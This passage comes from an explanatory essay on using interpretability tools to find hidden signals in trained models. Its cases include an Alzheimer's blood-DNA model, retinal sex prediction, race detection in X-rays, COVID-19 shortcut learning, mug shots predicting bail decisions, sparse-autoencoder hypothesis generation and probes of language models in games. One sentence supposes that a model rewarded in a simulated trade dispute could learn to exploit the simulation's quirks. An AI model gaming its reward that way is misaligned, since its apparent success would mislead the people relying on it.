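If the 25 people were 12 patients and 13 controls, they would form 156 patient-control pairs, and an AUROC of 0.78 would mean that the formula ranked about 122 of those pairs correctly. With so few people, the true AUROC could be close to chance or close to perfect. The intervals for length and methylation also overlap a lot, so the test doesn't firmly establish that length is the better marker. The gain from 0.78 to 0.84 is even less certain.

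The resampling gives limited protection against luck because all 100 samples came from the same 81 people. A measure that separated those people by chance would tend to do so in most of the samples, and with 2,478 candidates, a few such measures are likely. The evidence against this explanation is the result on the 25 new people, which is a small test.

On data from Parkinson's patients, the final formula had an AUROC of 0.51, about the same as guessing. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the formula might distinguish Alzheimer's from Parkinson's. But a formula that fails on blood from a new source would also score about 0.51. A better test would compare blood from people with Alzheimer's, people with Parkinson's and healthy people, all processed in the same laboratory.

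As in chess and Go, the insight is mostly a new use of existing knowledge. Cancer researchers were already studying fragment lengths, and the team drew on their work when choosing the seven statistics. Pleiades' features gave the team reason to try length for Alzheimer's. Goodfire calls this hypothesis triage, which seems fair.

These are the companies' own results. They acknowledge that their groups are small, the population is narrow and the intervals are wide. They also say that length may predict Alzheimer's because of the disease or because of how the data were collected, and that only laboratory work can establish a biological cause. Goodfire's marketing is bolder. Its *Life Sciences* page calls the result the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model, and its *Customer Story* says Prima Mente needed to narrow down the possible signals to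 move towards approval by the US regulator.

No independent replication seems to have been published. The trade magazine GEN reports a success rate of 89 per cent for Pleiades in early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, and 97 per cent when combined with protein markers. Its account appears to rely on the company and doesn't define "success rate". The figures are also for the full model, not the 11 measures. Prima Mente is now running a study of Pleiades at 15 sites in the UK. Good results would show that the model works in practice, but would not by themselves show that fragment length is the reason.

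A new marker would also have to improve on existing blood tests. One of these measures a protein called p-tau217. Conference data reported in Alzforum's *Are Alzheimer's Blood Tests Ready for Primary Care?* suggest that this test is far better than a doctor's examination at detecting amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's. Researchers could measure both p-tau217 and fragment length in the same patients to see whether length improves the diagnosis. Until someone does, the finding is an interesting hypothesis that doctors cannot yet use.

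### Reading a patient's sex from the retina

Eye doctors can't tell whether a patient is a man or a woman from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on retinal photographs of 284,335 patients. The networks predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.97 for patients who were not in the training data.

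The network could also estimate age to within about three years on average, and it predicted serious heart and circulation problems over the next five years with an AUROC of 0.70. A standard European risk calculator scored 0.72 on the same patients, and combining it with the network also gave 0.72. The photographs did contain real information about risk, but it didn't measurably improve on what doctors could already calculate. But only 105 patients had such problems, so the study could easily have missed a small benefit.

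Poplin and colleagues produced heat maps of the regions that mattered for predicting sex. Three eye doctors, who didn't know what the maps were meant to explain, reviewed 100 of them and judged that 78 per cent highlighted the optic disc and 71 per cent the blood vessels. The maps don't show what about the disc differs between men and women. They also came from smaller, less accurate networks trained separately for the purpose, which may not use the same cues as the networks that scored 0.97.

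In 2020 Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the result. Later networks came close. One by Korot and colleagues, described in *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, reached 0.93, but its accuracy fell from 86.5 per cent to 78.6 per cent on photographs from an outside source. Poplin and colleagues had tested their networks only on new patients from the two programmes that supplied the training data, so those networks might also have lost accuracy elsewhere.

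Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), tried to turn the signal into features that people could name. They trained a network to predict sex from a few thousand photographs of healthy eyes, and it reached an AUROC of 0.73 on new photographs from their own hospital. As a control, they trained the same network on shuffled labels, and it did no better than chance. They then used the first network to alter photographs so that its score shifted toward male or female. The "male" versions gained thick, tube-like vessels and sharper optic discs.

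The researchers used these pictures and heat maps to form 14 hypotheses, such as that men's vessels branch more. They tested all 14 on 100 new photographs and retested the promising ones on another 400, and five held up. The table shows those five and disc size, which did not hold up. Each number is the difference between the average man and the average woman, in standard deviations.

| Retinal feature | First 100 photographs | Next 400 photographs |
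|---|---|---|
| More vessel branches in men | 1.07 | 0.27 |
| More vessel junctions in men | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Greater total vessel length in men | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| More vessel coverage in the upper quadrant near the temple in men | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Darker ring around the disc in men | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Larger optic disc in men | 0.71 | 0.12 (not significant) |

Every difference shrank in the larger set, as usually happens when researchers select the most promising results from a small one. The sharper disc edge, one of the most consistent patterns in the altered pictures, was not significant even in the first 100 photographs. People can therefore be wrong about what a network has learned, and retesting on separate photographs was essential.

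The evidence for some of the five is still weak. The reported p-values match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. With two-sided tests, vessel length and coverage would no longer be significant. The 500 photographs also came from only 367 patients, and including some patients more than once makes the results look a little stronger than they are.

Delavari and colleagues then taught the features to 26 eye doctors and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. Participants saw pairs of photographs, one of a man's eye and one of a woman's, and had to pick out the man's. Both groups began at about 52 per cent, close to chance. After a lesson of about 15 minutes, which included 50 practice pairs with feedback, both scored about 66 per cent. AUROC measures the rate of correct choices from such pairs, so this score is equivalent to an AUROC of 0.66,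 not far below the 0.73 of the researchers' network.

This is better evidence of learning than the study of four grandmasters, because it had many more participants and each judged 100 pairs before and after the lesson. It is less clear that they learned the five features. The difference in vessel junctions, for example, would let someone choose correctly from a pair only about 58 per cent of the time. If all five features were independent, the best way of combining them would give about 65 per cent, and the true figure is probably lower because branches, junctions and vessel length overlap. (These are rough calculations from the differences in the 400 photographs.)

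People who had to judge the features by eye did slightly better than that. They may have noticed other cues during the practice, or the test photographs may have shown clearer differences. A control group that practised with feedback but never heard about the features would help distinguish between these explanations. The skill has no direct medical use, since doctors already know their patients' sex. The researchers chose this task to test a method that might later find signs of disease.

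Researchers still haven't identified most of the original signal. The network that Delavari and colleagues trained scored only 0.73, so its features can't account for an AUROC of 0.97. Yamashita's group in Japan combined measurements that eye doctors already use into a formula that scored 0.78 in young adults. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports that women tend to have a more oval optic disc and one artery that runs closer to the centre of vision. Delavari and colleagues object that Yamashita's group tested about 40 measurements on one dataset without allowing for chance findings. In 2026, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still described the features behind the networks' predictions as elusive.

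### Race in an X-ray that nobody can recognise

Radiologists generally believe they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On X-rays, the AUROC ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, even on images from hospitals outside the training data. It was lower for breast scans, at 0.81. The researchers treat race as a social category, distinct from genetic ancestry.

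They then tried to find the signal by removing information from the images. One filter removed the broad shapes of the body and left only fine detail. Networks trained on the filtered images still predicted race well, even when the radiologists on the team could no longer recognize the images as X-rays. Shrinking an X-ray to a grid of 4 by 4 pixels left a little information about race, and in most cases networks did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole. The signal therefore doesn't seem to be confined to one place or level of detail.

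Familiar differences between patients didn't explain it either. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55, and diagnoses reached at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65. The networks also performed well when all the images came from one hospital or one type of equipment.

The evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion in the paper's abstract that the networks don't rely on stand-ins for race, because each test rules out only the factors that the researchers measured. They accept later in the paper that many small differences together might explain part of the result. They also trained a network on data in which diseases were equally common in each group, and its AUROC was only 0.75. That could mean that disease matters more than the other tests suggest, or just that balancing the data left fewer images to learn from.

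*Drop the shortcuts* (Wang, Kuo and colleagues, 2024) reports that image augmentation, or training on altered copies of the images, makes networks worse at detecting race and makes their diagnoses fairer. If the alterations leave the anatomy intact, part of the racial signal probably comes from incidental properties of the image, such as brightness or contrast. Staff may also position patients or set up the machine differently for different groups. It would still be unclear how much of the signal comes from the body.

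The fact that networks can predict race also does not show that diagnostic networks use it. Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to find race, whereas a network trained to find pneumonia might ignore the same information. They write that diagnostic systems appear to use race, citing earlier work in which such systems missed disease more often in Black patients, but unequal error rates can have other causes. Researchers could test this directly by finding the direction for race in a diagnostic network, changing the activations along it, and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

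### How a COVID-19 detector can learn to recognise a hospital

Early in the pandemic, many researchers trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. They often took images of people with the disease from one collection and images of people without it from another. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* notes that most published papers took their images of people without COVID-19 from a database of children aged one to five at a hospital in Guangzhou. A network trained on these images and on X-rays of adult COVID-19 patients could get nearly every answer right by recognising children.

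The children's age is then a shortcut, like the snow behind the huskies. Researchers normally test a network on images they set aside before training, but that test would not reveal the shortcut, because those images come from the same collections and the shortcut works on them too.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that networks did well on new images from the dataset they were trained on but lost half of their predictive performance on images from a different one. The researchers had hoped that a dataset from a single region would contain fewer shortcuts, but networks trained on such a dataset also did well only on images from it.

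Obvious clues such as age are only part of the problem. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* describes an attempt to remove them by avoiding large age differences and low-quality copies and by cropping every image to the lungs, but networks still learned to recognise where the images came from. This may be because very ill patients have their X-rays taken lying down, while others stand. A hospital may also keep one machine for its COVID-19 ward, and that machine may leave a recognisable trace in its images.

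Such a clue alone can raise a network's AUROC well above chance. Suppose that 40 of 100 patients at one hospital have pneumonia, but only 2 of 100 at another. A network that identifies the hospital but detects no signs of pneumonia gives everyone at the first hospital a high score and everyone at the second a low one. Its AUROC is 0.79 across all 200 patients but 0.5 within either hospital, where every patient gets the same score.

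Real pneumonia detectors have had this problem. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions. According to *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, its models predicted pneumonia by learning where an X-ray came from. *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* cites a systematic review that found none of the COVID-19 detectors it covered to be of potential clinical use, because of flawed methods and biases.

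### Why the inside of the model can't settle it

The analysis of Pleiades can't rule out that DNA fragment lengths differed between Alzheimer's patients and controls because of how their blood was handled. If the patients' blood had sat in the tube longer, and cells had broken down in the meantime and released extra DNA, fragment lengths would differ for reasons unrelated to the brain. There is no evidence that this happened, but if it had, a probe could still read length from Pleiades' activations, the sparse autoencoder would still find features for length, and removing those features would still make the diagnosis worse.

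Interpretability tools examine how a model gets from its input to its output, but whether a pattern is a biomarker or a shortcut depends on how it got into the input. The tools can still help, because a pattern is much easier to investigate once people know what it is. If Goodfire had found features for the date of a blood test, everyone would have immediately suspected a shortcut. Length is harder to judge because disease and storage could both plausibly affect it.

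The most familiar test is to try the network at a new hospital, where a clue that depends on the first hospital's equipment should fail, as it did for the COVID-19 detectors. Pleiades' 11 measures passed a small test of this kind. But DeGrave and colleagues caution that success at a new hospital isn't enough, because the new hospital may have the same shortcut. If very ill patients lie down for their X-rays everywhere, a network that detects lying down will work everywhere, but doctors will learn only what they could already see by looking at the patient. The race signal also carries over well to new hospitals, and a diagnostic network that relied on it would still be using a shortcut.

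Matching patients and controls on a factor helps rule it out as the explanation for a result. In the Pleiades training group, patients and controls had similar ages and a similar balance of men and women, so neither age nor sex should explain its result there. Matching the time of day, the clinic and the hours before processing would rule out several more explanations. But researchers can match only for factors they have thought of and recorded, which is why Gichoya and colleagues could rule out so many explanations for the race signal without finding the right one.

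Researchers can also search a dataset for shortcuts before training a model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each respond to one irrelevant property, such as the sharpness of an image. If such a network can separate the COVID-19 images from the others, the dataset contains that shortcut. The test found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a popular public collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had put together. It can only find shortcuts that someone has built a network to detect.

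*Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* describes another check, which regrouped patients at one hospital so that other kinds of pneumonia also counted as positive. If a supposed COVID-19 detector does just as well on this task, it is probably detecting pneumonia in general. It would then be picking up a real sign of illness rather than a trace of the hospital, but not the sign of COVID-19 that its developers had claimed to find.

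Interventions can give stronger evidence if they change the suspected cause but not the patient's condition. Researchers could copy one hospital's text label onto X-rays from another and see whether the predicted risk rises. For Pleiades, they could divide each person's blood between two tubes and process one immediately and the other a day later. If the delay changed the diagnosis, storage could be part of the explanation. If not, storage would be a much less likely explanation, though others would remain.

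Finally, a biological mechanism would explain why the pattern exists. A disproportionate number of the 11 measures count DNA fragments shorter than the stretch wrapped around a nucleosome, and Goodfire suggests that disease may disturb the way cells package their DNA. Researchers could grow brain and immune cells from people with and without Alzheimer's, collect the DNA that dying cells release, and handle all the samples identically. If the patients' cells released more short fragments from the regions of the genome that the 11 measures cover, blood storage would be unlikely to explain the pattern.

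## Judges and mug shots: finding hidden influences on human decisions

A network that diagnoses pneumonia by recognising the hospital has learned the wrong thing. But when a network predicts people's decisions, finding that it uses an irrelevant cue can be a discovery, because the people may be using that cue too. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) used this idea in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* to look for hidden influences on judges.

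In the United States, a judge usually decides within a day or two of an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The wait typically lasts two to four months, and jail can affect a defendant's family, livelihood and chances of pleading guilty. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or commit another offence.

### How much a photograph predicts

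Ludwig and Mullainathan collected records and mug shots from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, for arrests between January 2017 and January 2020. They had 51,751 usable cases, and judges had detained about 23 per cent of the defendants. The researchers trained one model on each defendant's charge, criminal record, age and sex, and a separate network on only the photograph.

On cases outside the training data, the two models together had an AUROC of 0.780, and the photograph network alone had 0.625. Guessing would score 0.5, so the photograph accounted for 0.125 of the combined model's 0.280 improvement over guessing, or about 45 per cent. Measured by R², the share of the variation in decisions that a model accounts for, the photograph supplied about 27 per cent of what the combined model could predict.

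These are shares of a small total, since the combined model accounts for only 11 per cent of the variation in judges' decisions and the photograph for 3 per cent. Even so, judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the highest photograph scores 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. The difference in jailing rates between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was only 4.8 points.

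Some of the photograph's predictive power comes from things researchers already knew about. For example, the network scored men almost 12 points higher than women. Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore paid people online to rate the photographs for skin tone and for four traits that psychologists had linked to snap judgements: attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. They also showed people pairs of defendants and asked which one the judge had jailed. These guesses should reflect any cue people can recognise, even if they can't put it into words.

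Age, sex, race, skin tone and the four traits together accounted for 1.6 per cent of the variation in decisions. The network's score alone accounted for 3.3 per cent, and all of these plus the guesses accounted for 3.8 per cent. So the network adds about two percentage points to what the known features account for, more than those features account for on their own.

People guessed correctly only 51.4 per cent of the time, but comparing this with the network's AUROC would be unfair. Each pair matched in sex, race and approximate age, so people could not use those cues as the network could. The R² comparison is fairer because it accounts for these cues.

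Researchers who try many models on the same data can end up with results that hold only for that data. To guard against this, Ludwig and Mullainathan set aside 19,009 cases and did not use them until the journal had accepted their article. The main results were similar in those cases.

### Turning the pattern into words

A heat map of important pixels would not reveal what the network had found. When the researchers made one for a network that estimates age, it highlighted almost the whole face and could not show how a face would have to change to look older.

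They instead generated pairs of faces that differed mainly in predicted detention. To do this, they trained a generative adversarial network, which consists of two competing networks. One, the generator G, turns a list of numbers z into a picture, and the other is trained to distinguish these pictures from real mug shots. As both improve, the generator's pictures become more realistic.

The next step is to change z so that the detention score rises. If m is the network that predicts detention, each small step is in principle

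new z = z + η ∇m(G(z)),

where ∇ gives the direction in which the score rises fastest and η sets the size of the step. Changing the pixels directly would soon produce something that no longer looked like a face. Changing z avoids this because the generator has learned to draw only mug shots. In one example, the researchers started from a single invented man and produced one version with a predicted detention rate of 13 per cent and another with 41 per cent.

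People may see whatever they expect in such pictures. Ludwig and Mullainathan compare this to an inkblot test, so they asked people who had no part in the research to interpret the pictures. They first tried the procedure on age. Without being told what the difference was, people learned to pick the older face 98 per cent of the time, and 82 per cent of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

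Then 54 people each saw 50 pairs of mug shots that differed in predicted detention. They guessed which face had the higher predicted detention and learned after each guess whether they were right. Their accuracy began close to chance but reached 67 per cent after 30 pairs. Nearly 40 per cent said the faces differed in how well-groomed they were.

To look for a second feature, the researchers trained a new network on pairs of detained and released defendants who matched in grooming and skin tone. Another 52 people studied faces generated with this network. About 22 per cent of their comments described the low-scoring faces as fuller, wider or heavier, a feature the researchers call "heavy-faced".

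The procedure can find only features that the generator can draw and that people can name. Ludwig and Mullainathan accept that it can't produce a concept that nobody yet understands. This makes it a poor way to search for the concepts that only machines represent, which Been Kim called M−H. But it can show that a familiar concept matters where people had not thought to look for it.

### What the two features are worth

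The people who named a feature might have been wrong about what the network had learned. A separate group of 343 people therefore rated all the mug shots in the training and test data for grooming, and another group rated the test photographs for facial heaviness. Two people's ratings of the same defendant's grooming correlated at only 0.14, so the researchers averaged about 11 ratings for each test photograph.

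Judges detained well-groomed and heavy-faced defendants less often. The table gives the difference in percentage points. The adjusted column shows the difference with the other new feature, the known features and people's guesses held constant. Its figures are the published coefficients multiplied by the spread of the ratings.

| Feature | Top quarter compared with bottom quarter | One standard deviation higher | One standard deviation higher, adjusted |
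|---|---|---|---|
| Well-groomed | −5.5 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| Heavy-faced | −7.0 | −2.8 | −2.6 |

Adjusting for the known features hardly changes the result for heavy faces, but it halves the result for grooming and leaves it only borderline significant. The evidence that grooming adds something to the known features is therefore much weaker than the evidence for heavy faces. This is surprising, since people found grooming easier to name.

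The two features are also a small part of what the network learned. Together with all the known features, they account for 27 per cent of the variation in its predictions. Some of the rest must be error, but there could be many more influences to find. Researchers could also check whether the network uses grooming itself, or something that tends to accompany it, by editing only the grooming in a set of synthetic faces and measuring how much the detention score changes.

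To find out whether people in the courts already knew about these features, Ludwig and Mullainathan asked 15 staff members at a public defender's office and a legal aid society what influences judges. Race was the only aspect of appearance anyone mentioned. After seeing pairs of mug shots, a few brought up grooming, and one something like a heavy face.

The experts' 360 guesses about judges' decisions accounted for about 1.7 per cent of the variation in those decisions, as did the network's predictions. Together, the guesses and predictions accounted for 3.4 per cent. This suggests that the two relied on largely different cues, and that the experts recognised things in a face that the network had missed. The sample was small, though, and included no judges.

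### Does the face sway the judge?

A well-groomed defendant may have other advantages. The network had no access to the arrest report, the lawyers' arguments or the relatives who came to the hearing, all of which may influence the judge. If people with supportive families look tidier, grooming could predict release even if the judge never looked at the defendant.

Ludwig and Mullainathan tested several explanations of this kind. People rated the photographs for signs of poverty and poor mental health, and for the large eyes and small chin of a "baby face", which earlier research had linked to leniency. Adjusting for these ratings, or for whether the arrest was on drug charges, did not remove the association between either new feature and judges' decisions. But a stranger's impression of a photograph is a poor measure of income or mental health, so substantial confounding could remain.

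Money is a particular concern because of how the researchers defined release. They counted defendants as released if the judge freed them without bail or if they paid their bail within three days. If two defendants receive the same bail and only the better-groomed one can afford it, the data show one release and one detention, even though the judge treated them alike. Researchers could check for this by using the bail the judge set as the outcome instead of whether the defendant went home.

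An experiment gives some evidence that appearance itself matters. Participants chose which of two fictional defendants to detain, and the researchers randomly varied the defendants' criminal records and the grooming or heaviness of their faces. Participants more often detained the less groomed or thinner-faced defendant. The effects were modest, equivalent to moving a defendant up by 4 and 6 percentile points in predicted risk of rearrest. Because of the random assignment, differences in family support or bail money can't explain these effects, but the participants were not judges and their choices were hypothetical.

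Judges might also have a good reason to respond to faces if faces indicate risk. To test this, Ludwig and Mullainathan compared how strongly judges respond to predicted risk and to faces. Detention rises by 0.61 points for each 1-point rise in predicted rearrest, and by 0.70 points for each 1-point rise in the photograph score. For risk to explain the response to faces, rearrest would have to rise by 0.70/0.61, or about 1.14, points for each 1-point rise in the photograph score. Among released defendants, it rose by only 0.61 points.

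Nobody can observe whether jailed defendants would have committed further offences, and the relation might be stronger for them. But it would have to be nearly five times as strong to make up the difference, which seems implausible. Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively conclude that the judges are making errors. By their figures, risk could still explain about half of the response, so it would be wrong to treat all of the face's influence as a mistake.

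### From influence to better decisions

The mug-shot network predicts whom judges jail, not whom they should jail, so a court that used it as an adviser would repeat the judges' errors. It is valuable because judges can use it to find errors to correct. A judge who learns that heavy-faced defendants are released more often can look again at a thin-faced defendant with the same record.

Nobody has tested whether this knowledge makes judges decide better. Judges might not notice the influence in their own cases, or they might overcorrect. Researchers could tell a random half of a court's judges about the two features and see whether the link between appearance and detention weakens without an increase in rearrests or missed hearings.

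Courts could also change the hearing so that judges don't have to correct for the influence of a defendant's appearance. Ludwig and Mullainathan suggest experiments that vary the size of the video screen on which defendants appear, or their actual grooming before the hearing. If a shave and a clean shirt made release more likely, public defenders could offer them to every client, even before anyone knew why grooming matters.

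### Objections to predicting from faces

Predicting anything about a defendant from a face recalls phrenology, the discredited practice of reading character from the shape of the skull. Ludwig and Mullainathan reply that their network predicts the judge's behaviour, not the defendant's. This difference is important, but people who use the work outside the study may ignore it. In the study's data, defendants with higher photograph scores are rearrested more often. Ludwig and Mullainathan warn that police may choose whom to arrest partly by appearance, in which case the rearrest data contain the same bias. Someone selling a face scanner to police departments could quote the correlation and leave out the warning.

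The people in the photographs also never agreed to take part. The sheriff's office had published the mug shots, and a university review board exempted the study because it used public data. About 69 per cent of those arrested were Black, roughly twice their share of the county's population, so any harm from such research would fall disproportionately on Black people. To avoid reinforcing stereotypes, Ludwig and Mullainathan printed only synthetic faces of white men.

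They also argue that their method has an ethical advantage over human intuition, because people can imagine links between a group and a bad outcome when the data contain none. But a link can be real in the data and still mislead, as the rearrest figures might. The objection is weakest when researchers use a network to study powerful people's decisions and then discard the network, and much stronger when anyone proposes to use it on defendants.

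### The same idea for text

Researchers can apply the same approach to news headlines, speeches or medical notes, and sparse autoencoders let them do so without generating pairs of examples. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, describe a method called HypotheSAEs. It starts from text embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a language model encodes whole passages, and has three steps:

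1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings.
2. Select the features that best predict an outcome, such as clicks on a headline.
3. Have a language model compare texts in which a feature is strongly active with texts in which it is inactive, and describe the difference.

Each description is a hypothesis, such as that headlines which mention surprise or shock get a different number of clicks. For the second step, researchers can use a method called LASSO, which looks for weights β that solve

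minimise Σ(yᵢ − β · zᵢ)² + λ‖β‖₁,

where yᵢ is the outcome for text i, zᵢ lists its features, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty is the sum of absolute values that Schut and colleagues used for chess, and it again pushes most of the weights to zero. If two features are active in nearly the same headlines, LASSO will often keep only one, so a rejected feature may still matter.

The description can be wrong even when the feature predicts well. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) explains how to check it. A second language model reads other texts and marks those that fit the description, and researchers compare its marks with the feature's activity. One feature from speeches in the US Congress is labeled "criticizes inaction or lack of progress by Congress". It is active for complaints that a bill contains no action and for the saying that evil triumphs when good men do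 nothing. The label is reasonable, but the feature seems to cover inaction more broadly.

Movva and colleagues first tested HypotheSAEs on artificial tasks for which they knew the right hypotheses. HypotheSAEs beat the other methods by at least 0.06 in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the right hypotheses and penalises wrong ones. They report that on real data it produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as the alternatives, and used between a tenth and a hundredth of the computing that recent methods based on language models need. They also report new findings about how Democrats' and Republicans' speeches differ and what draws readers to headlines.

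A feature may still predict an outcome for reasons other than the words themselves. Congressional speeches produced a feature for North Dakota, which could predict a speaker's party just because of who represents the state. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts the second step to this problem. Researchers choose factors to hold constant, such as the speaker's state, and the method selects features that still predict the outcome. Like matching patients in medicine, this can't account for factors that nobody measured. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) instead uses the features to represent the confounders in a text, so that researchers can adjust for them when estimating the effect of something else.

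Testing many features also produces false discoveries. If 1,000 features had no relation to clicks, about 50 would still pass the usual 5 per cent significance test. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) therefore argues for pairing this kind of search with statistical tests designed for many hypotheses.

### Discovering concepts and acting on them

HypotheSAEs appeared when many researchers were losing confidence in sparse autoencoders. Peng and colleagues, including several HypotheSAEs developers, describe two large evaluations with disappointing results. In one, researchers trained classifiers for 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers using a sparse autoencoder's features did no better than those using the language model's own activations. In the other, which covered 500 concepts, asking a language model whether a concept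 was present worked better than using the autoencoder. Prompting was also better at making a model talk about a chosen concept. After such results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

Peng and colleagues argue that all these tasks start from a concept somebody has already chosen. Someone who wants to detect basketball players can train a probe on the full activations, which contain information that the autoencoder leaves out. Without a known concept, researchers can't train a probe, but they can search an autoencoder's list of candidate concepts for ones that predict clicks, votes or illness.

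Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" when researchers could not have named it as the answer to their question. The concept itself may be ordinary. Everyone understands surprise, for example, but an editor may not know that it affects how many people open an article. Both features from the mug-shot study would meet this modest standard of novelty, but meeting it would not show that a network has a concept people lack.

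The same approach can compare AI systems. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses it to look for differences between language models' answers. The paper reports that xAI's Grok 4 asked users for more context much more often than OpenAI's GPT-5, a difference the method found without anyone deciding in advance to count such requests.

Other methods can outperform sparse autoencoders at discovery, too. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) introduces a method that requires no training. It stores 26 million activations, each with its surrounding text, and lets a language model search them. To find out what an activation represents, the model retrieves similar ones, proposes a concept that their texts share, subtracts that concept and searches again. This method did better than a sparse autoencoder at listing the main concepts in Wikipedia passages and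 summaries of congressional bills, and at detecting and steering concepts.

This seriously challenges the claim that autoencoders have a special advantage at discovery, but it doesn't refute HypotheSAEs. Balasubramanian and Feizi used a general-purpose autoencoder, whereas Movva and colleagues train one for each dataset. They also looked for the main themes of a single passage, not for features that predict an outcome across thousands of texts. And their own method did poorly on the bills until they added some legal documents to its store, which they could not do for the autoencoder without retraining it. A direct test would give both methods the same headlines and count how many of each method's hypotheses predict clicks on new headlines.

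Researchers running such a test should also train several autoencoders and give priority to the hypotheses that recur. Paulo and Belrose, in a 2025 paper cited by *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), report that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. A hypothesis from one autoencoder may therefore depend partly on chance, like AlphaZero's preference for the Berlin defence. A news site could then randomly show readers one of two headlines that differ only in the proposed feature and measure whether the feature changes what people click.

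## Language models: do they hold strategic knowledge beyond ours?

HypotheSAEs searches a language model's encodings of texts for patterns that predict what people do. Language models might also contain useful ideas about business, policy or diplomacy that nobody has had. This is harder to show for a language model than for AlphaZero, which learned chess without seeing a human game.

### Why language models are a harder case

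Language models learn largely from text that people wrote, so if a model suggests a surprising way to run an auction, the idea may come from an obscure paper. Schut and colleagues could check whether AlphaZero's concepts were new by comparing them with the games of grandmasters. The nearest equivalent for a language model would be to search its training text, which is enormous and often secret. Even a thorough search could miss the idea if it was worded differently.

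Feedback on strategy outside games is also slow and noisy. Suppose companies' usual approach to acquisitions succeeds 50 per cent of the time and a new one succeeds 60 per cent of the time. After 100 acquisitions with the new approach, the difference would be only twice the typical sampling error. A company that makes two acquisitions a year would need 50 years to collect that evidence, and by then its market would have changed. The texts that models learn from have the same problem, because an executive writing a memoir may credit a strategy with a success that was mostly luck.

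Language models could still plausibly have strategic knowledge that people lack. A model draws on far more text than anyone could read, so it might connect a result in biology with a problem in trade policy when no person knows both subjects. Developers also train models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers and can teach a model things its texts don't contain. OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts suggest that language models can produce results that nobody had written down.

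A computer can check a proof in Lean, but no comparable check exists for a plan to end a trade dispute. Developers could instead reward a model for success in a simulated dispute. The model might then learn to exploit quirks of the simulation, much as the Go adversary learned to exploit KataGo.

### Better results and new concepts

Forecasting tournaments are among the easier ways to measure judgement about real events. One common score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 80 per cent scores 0.04, and one who gave it 60 per cent scores 0.16.

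A model could forecast better than people without having any concept that people lack. Suppose five analysts study an election and each overlooks a different one of five important facts. A model that has read all five of their reports could make a better forecast than any of the analysts, even though at least one of them already knew each fact it used. It could also do better because it updates its forecasts every hour or is less prone to overconfidence.

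The result of a negotiation also depends on the opponent, so a model that gets good deals from other language models may have found a weakness that people don't share. In a simulated crisis, the designers decide how each government responds, so a winning strategy may reflect their assumptions more than it reflects diplomacy. High scores in any of these settings would be good evidence of skill, but researchers would still have to find out what the model was doing differently and whether it was new.

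### What language models represent during a game

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu look for strategic information inside three language models whose activations anyone can inspect: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B.

In the simplest game, two players repeatedly choose A or B at the same time. The model receives the points for each combination and all the earlier choices, but not the opponent's strategy, which is a fixed probability of choosing A. The second game is a simplified poker in which three players each hold one card from a deck of 20. The third is The Chameleon, a party game in which every player except one knows a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who doesn't know it.

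The researchers recorded a model's activations just before it chose an action and used linear probes to predict the hidden facts. They also asked the model to state the same facts. The probes were more accurate than the model's answers about the opponent's strategy, the game's Nash equilibrium, an opponent's card and the identity of the uninformed player. The model's answers were better only for the secret word, where the researchers had to use a cruder readout instead of a trained probe.

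This comparison favours the probes, which were trained on hundreds or thousands of games labelled with the right answers. A probe might also work out the answer itself instead of reading it from the model's activations. To test this, Sobotka and colleagues trained an equally simple predictor on the visible facts of the repeated game. It estimated the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe on Llama's activations. This is unsurprising, since the strategy can be estimated by counting how often the opponent has played A. But the predictor did no better than chance at finding the equilibrium, while the probe did much better. Llama therefore seems to have done part of the equilibrium calculation.

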